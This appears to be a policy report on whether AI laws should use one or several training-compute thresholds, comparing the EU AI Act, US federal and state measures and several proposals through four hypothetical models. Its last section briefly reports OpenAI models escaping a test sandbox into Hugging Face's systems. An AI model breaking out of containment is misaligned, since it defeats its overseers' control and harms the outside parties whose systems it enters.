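# Should AI regulation use several compute thresholds rather than one?

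## What compute thresholds measure and how tiers are built from them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which the developer of an AI model takes on a legal duty. It counts the arithmetic operations used to train the model, and several governments have used this number to help decide which models to regulate most closely. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a compute threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also uses one. Two measures that are not in force also included compute thresholds. President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and California's governor vetoed the other, SB 1047, after the legislature passed it.

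These measures differ in where they set compute thresholds and how many they use. Some lawmakers set one threshold and attach every duty to it. Others set two or more, with heavier duties above each.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model, whereas the FLOP per second that chip makers quote is a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed.

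Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much compute, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23. Thresholds that look close on the page can therefore be far apart in practice. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, governance researchers whose paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) is the main source for the case in favour of compute thresholds, estimate that a 10^25 training run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million.

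For language models there is a handy shortcut:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the small pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that it trains on. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

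The rest of this report uses four invented models as test cases. Model A's training compute is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Rough compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | $4.4 million |
| B | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | $25 million |
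| C | 1 trillion | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 | $170 million |
| D (biology) | 10 billion | 5 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | $210,000 |

The bills simply scale up or down from Heim and Koessler's $7 million, which assumes a cheap rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and covers only the final large training run, with no staff costs. Model D trains on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. It uses less compute than the real biology model ESM3, which took about 10^24 FLOP according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026). Even Model C uses less compute than today's largest models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates the leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

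The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* offer the shortcut only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so counting all of them would make the estimate far too high.

Still, multiplying parameters by training tokens is much better than looking at size alone. Among the real models in the Commission's annex, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens, so it took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and is the only one of the two above 10^23.

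Developers can also estimate compute from hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move any of the four invented models across a power of ten.

What to count is a bigger source of trouble, since no agreed standard exists. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on bulk data. Research linking compute to performance is about that stage, they argue, and the fine-tuning that follows usually added only about 1% to the total. (That was in 2024, and later training has come to spend a larger share on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.)

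Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count more than the initial training run. California's SB 53 (2025) includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For its 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The compute used to train a stronger "parent" model does not count, even when the new model learns from the parent's outputs (distillation).

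Existing thresholds also leave out the compute used to answer users' questions once a model is in use. For a popular model, this can eventually exceed the compute used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that bases a duty on this compute.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through capability. Research on scaling laws has found that as developers put more compute into training, a model's prediction error falls in a fairly regular way, and lower error tends to go with better performance on real tasks. A more capable model can do more damage, because people can misuse it for more dangerous things and more of them will come to rely on it. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler accept that this makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

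They still prefer compute because the better proxies are awkward to use. A developer plans its compute budget before training starts, since it has to secure the chips, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. A compute rule can therefore require tight security during training, when a thief might already want the model. Compute is also harder to fake than a test score. If today's methods are held fixed, a developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold ends up with a weaker model, but it could make a strong model do badly on a benchmark and lose very little.

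Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or model design. This advantage is still mostly potential. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the regimes it examines all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

Finally, more compute costs more money. A well-funded university laboratory could afford the compute for model D but not for model C, so a threshold at 10^26 leaves the laboratory out without a special exemption for universities. This protection weakens over time because the compute a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years.

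California's legislators evidently wanted much the same things. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year, favoring ones that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify.

Because compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler would give thresholds a limited role. A developer that crosses one should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. A few precautions, such as stronger security, can also start at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The safeguards a model ultimately needs should generally depend on the test results rather than on compute. They also think most AI law should not depend on compute at all, since a small model can infringe copyright as well as a large one can, and discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model.

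Their paper can be read two ways on whether to use several compute thresholds. They hold that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, which suggests duties that grow with compute. But the second stage of their scheme is a capability test, and they never ask for a second compute threshold there.

### Four ways to draw the lines

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states, "Most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries." A threshold sorts models or developers into tiers, which are groups whose members have the same duties. Lawmakers have done this sorting in four ways.

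The simplest design is a single compute threshold. If it is set at 10^26, model C is covered and A, B and D are not, and every developer above the threshold has the same obligations. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* came close to this design. Its main test also required a training cost above $100 million, but a model had to meet both conditions to be covered at all, so there was still only one boundary.

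A graduated design has several compute thresholds, and a model's duties increase as it crosses each one. With thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26, models A and D would have no duties, B would have some, and C would have those and more. The EU uses a version of this design, with thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25.

Executive Order 14110 also contained two numbers, but they did something else. It set 10^26 for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Model D would have crossed the biology line, and its developer would have owed the government the same kinds of report as the developer of C, which took 800 times as much compute. No model picked up further duties by growing past a second line. Each kind of model had one line of its own. (Heim and Koessler are unsure that a separate biology line makes sense, since specialised biological tools need about a hundredth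 of the compute of general models and evidence on how they scale is thin.)

SB 53 combines a single compute threshold with a revenue test. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If a start-up and a large company each trained model C, they would therefore have different obligations.

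People often call all of these designs except the single line "tiered," but duties grow with compute only in the graduated design. This difference matters because an argument for another design may not support a second compute line. A good argument for treating poorer companies more lightly supports a revenue test like SB 53's, but neither it nor a good argument for monitoring biology models at a smaller scale is by itself a reason to add a second compute line.

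### What crossing a line settles

Thresholds also differ in legal force. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (in effect, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Model C meets that definition, and the law gives its developer no procedure for arguing that it is harmless.

At the EU AI Act's upper threshold, regulators instead presume that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception, using benchmark results for instance, but the burden of proof is on the developer and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept planned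 safeguards as evidence that a model poses no systemic risk, because it treats them as part of managing that risk.

Model B, at 3.6 × 10^25, is well over the threshold, but it may be nowhere near the most advanced if the leading models are near 10^27. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. B's developer could therefore at least argue that the model is not among the most advanced, an argument that would not help if the threshold were a definition.

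A right to contest helps only developers whose models the 10^25 FLOP threshold catches by mistake. For models the threshold misses, the Commission can separately designate a model below it, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that this power could apply to ESM3. The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is even less rigid, because the Commission describes it as an "indicative criterion" in guidelines that do not bind developers. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a versatile model below 10^23 FLOP may be.

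Under a definition, developers know whether the law covers them, but mistakes remain until someone changes the law. A presumption lets officials correct mistakes case by case, but this takes up their time and leaves developers less certain. It also lets them exempt a model like B without adding another threshold, so a graduated law has to work better than a single threshold that developers can contest, not just better than a rigid one.

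### The question

The question here is whether a second or third compute threshold, with different duties attached, would improve an AI law that already uses one. Whether AI law should use compute at all is a separate dispute.

Whether to add a second threshold depends on the models that fall between the two. If a law has one threshold at 10^26 and legislators add a lighter set of duties at 10^25, nothing changes for A, C or D, but B's developer goes from having no duties to having some. If the only threshold is at 10^25 and legislators move the heaviest duties up to 10^26, C's developer keeps the same duties and B's developer has fewer. The second threshold is worth adding only if models like B call for some duties but not all of them, and if compute identifies those models well enough.

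## Where existing laws draw their lines

### The European Union

Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's adds duties as a model's training compute grows, and lawmakers came to that design late. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, classified AI by its use, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by June 2023 the European Parliament wanted duties for every developer of a "foundation model", roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose model. France, Germany and Italy thought this went too far, and in November 2023 they argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models themselves.

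In December 2023, negotiators compromised on two tiers. All general-purpose models are subject to some documentation and copyright duties, and only the most capable are also subject to safety duties. The negotiators set the line between the tiers at 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so the line was just below the best-known model of the day and above nearly all others. Model B, at 3.6 × 10^25, would have been among the largest models in the world.

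The Act contains only that one compute figure. Its lower tier depends on whether a model is general enough, and the European Commission put a number on this in its guidelines of July 2025. The consultation draft proposed 10^22, and the final version raised it to 10^23. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm comparison, notes that officials also dropped the draft's legal presumption and now call the number an indication. Raising the number spared some very small projects. A 10^22 run costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. The 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's annex, at 7.5 × 10^22, is over the draft threshold but under the final one. The Commission describes 10^23 as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the shortcut formula.

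To meet the test, a model must have enough compute and must also generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Model D has three times the necessary compute but produces biological sequences, so it does not meet the test. Its developer would have EU duties only if the model turned out to be good at a wide range of tasks.

Model A's developer must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, and give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its limits. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative in the EU. These obligations apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

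Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer has safety duties in addition to those of the lower tier. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware from theft and misuse.

Open-source developers also lose an exemption above the upper threshold. Suppose model A's developer releases it under a free licence, makes no money from it, and publishes the parameters along with information on the model's design and use. That developer can skip the technical documentation, the information for other companies and the EU representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Model B used a bit less than six times as much compute, which puts it above the threshold, so its developer would have the full set of duties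 even if it released the model in the same way.

If a developer persuades the Commission that its model is an exception, the upper tier's extra duties end when the Commission notifies the developer. The Commission can also place a model below the line in the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a large effect on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there. The upper tier therefore depends on more than the 10^25 compute threshold, and Model A could end up in it partly because so many companies rely on it.

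These duties carried no fines for their first year, until the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU also amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that Mayer Brown (2026) describes as aiming to simplify implementation and reduce overlap with other laws. The 10^25 threshold may also change, since an internal Commission note listed a review of it among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

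### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, just under six weeks before the EU deal, and it required much less. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the federal government. Their reports covered the training run and its security, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of any adversarial safety tests. The order did not require companies to pass those tests before releasing a model.

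The order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models reflected a worry that a model of genes or proteins might help someone design a dangerous pathogen even if it was trained with far less compute than a leading chatbot.

The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. At full speed, such a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. The speed threshold therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable general model in a reasonable time.

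All of these numbers were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. The department had proposed a reporting rule but not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### California's two attempts

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* used the order's 10^26 figure and attached far heavier duties to it. Before training began, the bill required a developer to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut everything down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and the bill barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of this. From 2026 it would also have required an annual independent audit and an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive.

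The bill's cost threshold could be harder to meet than its compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's low rental price, a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, which is below the required $100 million. A developer paying that price would have stayed outside the bill until its run reached about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Model C, at a cost of $170 million, meets both conditions.

SB 1047 contained a second, lower compute figure, which determined who was responsible for a modified model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the same duties as the original developer. The figure did not create a lower tier of regulation, because training a model from scratch with 3 × 10^25 operations triggered no duties. The threshold was also high, since the fine-tuning alone had to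 use nearly as much compute as all of model B's training.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks, regardless of where people used them or whether anyone relied on them for important decisions.

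If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, legislators could add a lower threshold or conclude that compute is the wrong measure. The complaint about use is harder to address with compute thresholds, however many there are, because training compute doesn't indicate whether the customer will be a hospital or a games company.

Newsom then convened the working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53. Its compute threshold is again 10^26, although the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need another law. Compared with the vetoed bill, SB 53 changed how demanding the duties are and who must meet the most demanding ones.

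Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it releases a model, with facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish certain employees for raising concerns about them.

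A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework covering, among other things, how it judges whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards follow from that judgment and how it keeps unreleased models secure. It must follow the framework and review it every year. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in its release reports and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company.

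SB 53 does allow graduated safeguards, but they are based on a model's capabilities rather than its compute. Each company chooses the capability levels at which it would consider a model dangerous and must set them out in its safety framework. Under the law, these levels "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A company could require stronger security once a model can give real help with a biological weapon, and stronger still once it can do most of the work of making one.

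The revenue threshold came out of bargaining. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Legislators raised the boundary for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, required a less demanding report from developers below that figure, and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. California's lighter tier is therefore largely a concession to companies with less revenue, and the analysis does not suggest that their models are safer.

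### New York and Illinois

The original version of New York's RAISE Act was closer to SB 1047. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it covered models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million in compute. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on such models, regardless of revenue.

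The original also covered some models below 10^26. According to the legal news site JD Supra, these were smaller models that a developer trained using a frontier model or its outputs, that had similar capabilities, and whose compute cost more than $5 million. If a company that had already spent enough to count as a large developer trained model B on the outputs of model C, and B came close to C's abilities, B would have been covered at $25 million, but model A, at $4.4 million, would not have been.

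None of this remains in the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with changes already agreed, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), and she signed the amending bill in March 2026. California's $500 million revenue test replaced the spending test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act also uses California's definition of a frontier model, which has no special rule for distilled models.

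The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, kept some differences from California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must also name their main owners in a statement filed with a new state office, and pay a share of the office's costs. The act exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

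On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the state Senate, has the same two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the transparency rules and follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. Disclosure and whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws are now similar enough to work as a national standard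 in practice.

In both states, smaller developers face lighter enforcement as well as less paperwork. The clauses that set fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, cover only large frontier developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained model C would have to report a serious incident, but those clauses set no fine if it didn't.

### Four models, two developers

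The table applies each measure to the four invented models. Including affiliates, one developer has annual revenue of $2 billion and the other $50 million. The smaller developer would need investors' money to train model C, because the compute costs more than three times its annual revenue. "Basic" means the duties a law places on everyone it covers, and "full" means those plus its heavier duties. Where a measure has only one set of duties, the table names them.

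| Measure | Developer's revenue | A (6.3 × 10^24) | B (3.6 × 10^25) | C (2.4 × 10^26) | D (biology, 3 × 10^23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Either | Basic | Full, unless the developer wins an exception | Full, unless the developer wins an exception | Probably none |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Either | None | None | Reports to government | Reports to government |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Either | None | None | All of the bill's duties | None |
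| California SB 53 | $2 billion | None | None | Full | None |
| California SB 53 | $50 million | None | None | Basic | None |
| New York RAISE Act, amended (from 2027) | $2 billion | None | None | Full | None |
| New York RAISE Act, amended (from 2027) | $50 million | None | None | Basic | None |
| Illinois act (in stages, 2027 and 2028) | $2 billion | None | None | Full, with yearly audit | None |
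| Illinois act (in stages, 2027 and 2028) | $50 million | None | None | Basic | None |

Revenue changes the result only for model C, and only under the three state laws. A company with $2 billion in revenue can train A and B without taking on any obligations under those laws, because the revenue test applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The executive order is the only measure that clearly covers model D. Only the EU's duties increase with compute, and only to a limited extent. Model C used almost seven times as much compute as B, but the same safety duties apply to both because the EU has no threshold above 10^25. Model A's duties are mostly about documentation and copyright. The AI Office can ask for A's technical file, which includes information on testing, but A's developer does not have to look for systemic risks or report serious incidents. The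 EU therefore has a single compute threshold for safety duties, as California does, but the EU's is ten times lower.

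## The argument for graduated duties and who supports it

The argument for a second compute threshold is that duties should be in proportion to risk. It has four premises:

1. The risk a model poses tends to rise with its training compute.
2. Some duties cost much more than others.
3. A cheap duty is worth imposing at a lower level of risk than an expensive one.
4. A law with a single line must therefore either burden too many developers or miss too many models.

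If all four hold, lawmakers should attach the cheap duties to a low line and the expensive ones to a higher line.

Some made-up figures show the mechanics. Suppose that a model trained with 10^25 operations would cause $4 million of harm on average if nobody regulated it, and that expected harm grows in step with compute. Light duties, such as publishing a report and reporting incidents, cost $200,000 per model and prevent 5% of the harm. Heavy duties, such as thorough testing, tight security and an audit, cost $20 million and prevent a further 50%. A duty is worth imposing when

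expected harm × share prevented > cost

so the light duties pay for themselves once expected harm passes $4 million, at 10^25 operations, and the heavy ones once it passes $40 million, at 10^26. Here are the results for three of the invented models. (Model D's risk is unlikely to follow the same curve, since it is a biology model.)

| Model | Expected harm | Net benefit of light duties | Net benefit of heavy duties |
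|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million | −$74,000 | −$18.7 million |
| B | $14.4 million | +$520,000 | −$12.8 million |
| C | $96 million | +$4.6 million | +$28 million |

Two thresholds assign the right duties to every model. A single threshold that triggers all the duties works best at about 9 × 10^25, where it covers C and exempts B. The only loss is the $520,000 that light duties on B would have gained. Setting the single threshold at 10^25 would be much worse, because B's developer would then have to meet the heavy duties too. The lower tier therefore adds only a little per model in this example, though the gains would add up if there were fifty models like B for every model like C.

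### Testing the premises

The argument only requires risk to rise with compute on average, but how fast it rises also matters. If expected harm grew with the square root of compute, ten times the harm would take a hundred times the compute, and the heavy duties would belong at 10^27 instead of 10^26. If risk barely changed between the two thresholds, the second would barely separate riskier models from safer ones.

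Some duties burden developers more than others. SB 53's release report mostly contains facts the developer already has, while Illinois's yearly audit means paying an outsider to examine the company. Approval before release could be a greater burden still, because it takes time. David Sacks warned that the kind of regulation favoured by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. Fortune (2026) replied that San Francisco's restaurants face plenty of regulation and there are still more than 3,000 of them, but the number of restaurants is no guide to how long an AI model would wait. In any case, queues are an objection to approval rules, since a developer that only has to file a report when it releases a model doesn't have to wait for anyone.

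A fixed cost is also proportionally larger for a cheaper project. A duty that costs $1 million adds 23% to model A's compute bill, 4% to B's and 0.6% to C's.

Whether a light duty makes sense at low risk depends on what it achieves. A report that nobody reads isn't worth even a small burden, while a demanding test that prevents most of the harm may be justified even at a low compute threshold. Light reporting duties do have one benefit that the example leaves out. They give officials information about models just below the threshold for heavier duties, which officials need to decide whether that threshold is in the right place.

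### Repairs that need only one line

The last premise is the weakest. A single threshold forces a choice between burdening too many developers and missing too many only if every developer above it has the same fixed duties. Lawmakers can vary those duties in several ways without adding a second compute threshold.

They could set one low threshold and attach only light duties to it. In the example, this handles A and B correctly but gives up the $28 million benefit of imposing heavy duties on C. This approach therefore works only if no model is dangerous enough to need heavy duties.

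Another option is a low compute threshold with heavy duties and an exemption for small companies. Protecting the developers least able to pay is reasonable, but this option doesn't match duties to risk. A rich company that trained B would still spend $20 million to prevent $7.2 million of harm. A start-up that trained C would have no duties, though its model would be as dangerous as a rich company's.

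A low compute threshold could also trigger a test, with the heavier duties depending on the result. Heim and Koessler recommend something close to this, and SB 53's safety frameworks work similarly once a developer is large enough. If a good test costs far less than $20 million, this should work better than a second compute threshold, because a test can identify an unusually dangerous B and exempt a harmless C. But developers can game a test, and its results come too late for duties that must start during training, such as security.

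Letting developers contest their classification, as the EU does, is manageable for a handful of models but would be slow and expensive for hundreds.

A single compute threshold with one fixed set of duties will therefore fit some models poorly. Adding a second threshold is one of several possible fixes. The case for it is strongest where a duty must begin during training and the danger has little to do with the company's size.

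### Proposals with several compute lines

Some proposals with several compute thresholds are far stricter than any existing law. One proposal from AI safety research would set two thresholds for training runs under an international agreement. Below the lower threshold, developers could test a model after training, as long as they kept its outputs away from people and vulnerable computer systems until they had tested it. Between the two thresholds, government or international inspectors would monitor the run, use a fixed share of its compute to test for dangerous capabilities, and have the power to pause it. Above the upper threshold, the agreement would forbid training unless every participating country and a supermajority of an expert board approved it.

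Under the scheme, both thresholds would rise slightly every day to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a limit ended, and the board could lower them quickly if someone discovered a way to get more from the same compute. The lower threshold determines when inspection has to happen, which a test of the finished model can't do.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, proposes specific thresholds in the appendixes to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would require companies to register any training run above 10^25 operations and would ban runs above 10^27. He would also ban running an AI system at more than 10^20 operations per second.

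Aguirre's proposal in effect includes a third line between these. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems would have to pay for any harm those systems cause, even if the developers weren't careless. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its model used less compute than a threshold set at least ten times below the cap, so at most 10^26. If the threshold were 10^26, the developers of models B and C would both have to register their runs, but only model B's could use this exemption. Model C's developer could avoid strict liability only on other grounds, such as showing that the model is weak, narrow or safe.

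Aguirre also proposes a separate set of five risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities. A model moves up according to how many of three qualities it has: autonomy, generality and intelligence at the level of a human expert. A model strong in one of them needs no permission or registration for training. If it is strong in two, the developer must register and then pass independent safety audits before release. If it is strong in all three, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts. Compute matters only in the top tier, where the 10^27 ban applies.

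Compute thresholds and capability tiers can classify the same model differently. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so the capability tiers would require nothing of its developer during training. But GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, which would still put it above the compute threshold for registration.

### Tiers by company size

In Congress, the proportionality argument has led to a bill that sorts companies into tiers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a single compute threshold of 10^26 and divides the developers above it into three groups by revenue and AI spending. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to House committees that day. Scott Franklin, another Republican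 sponsor, justified the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Every developer above the compute line would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an independent annual audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess whether its safeguards were adequate. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the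 Commerce Secretary could temporarily restrict any frontier developer's model, regardless of the company's size, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, yet those advances let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. If that happened, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold. The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws.

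In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold. Its framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, accept independent evaluation, run security programmes and publish regular risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as the companies the framework would cover, and possibly Meta. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

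So Anthropic's proposal has one compute threshold and one set of duties, which makes it less graduated than the FRONTIER Act even though it reaches further down. The table compares both with Aguirre's registration scheme, using the two hypothetical developers from earlier. In this example, the richer developer earns at least $500 million a year from AI and has spent between $1 billion and $10 billion on AI over three years.

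| Proposal | Developer's annual revenue | Model B (3.6 × 10^25) | Model C (2.4 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | $2 billion | None | Report, framework and yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act | $50 million | None | Report |
| Anthropic's framework | $2 billion | All duties | All duties |
| Anthropic's framework | $50 million | None | None |
| Aguirre's registration scheme | Either | Registration | Registration, and no exemption from strict liability based on compute |

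The start-up that trains C has some duties under the FRONTIER Act and none under Anthropic's framework, even though the framework's compute threshold is lower. Anthropic's framework would fully cover a company with large investors and nothing to sell yet if it spent $2 billion a year on AI research, because either revenue or spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act requires both, so the same company would stay in the lowest tier.

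In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Safety advocates thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but their main complaints were not about compute. They objected that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to go to court to block a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

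### Does a line at 10^26 miss powerful models?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report this. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons, neither of which involves the law's 10^26 compute threshold. SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. If California had added a second threshold at 10^25 and kept the same definition of an incident, OpenAI still wouldn't have had to report it.

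The incident did show that SB 53 can miss serious behaviour by very capable models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, now says the governor should have chosen the earlier one, SB 1047. But SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold, so the choice between the bills isn't about where to set the threshold either.

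OpenAI's request to California in August also did not address compute. The company, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend the law to frontier models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also wanted stronger security throughout development. These changes would make duties start earlier in a model's life but would add none for developers of smaller models.

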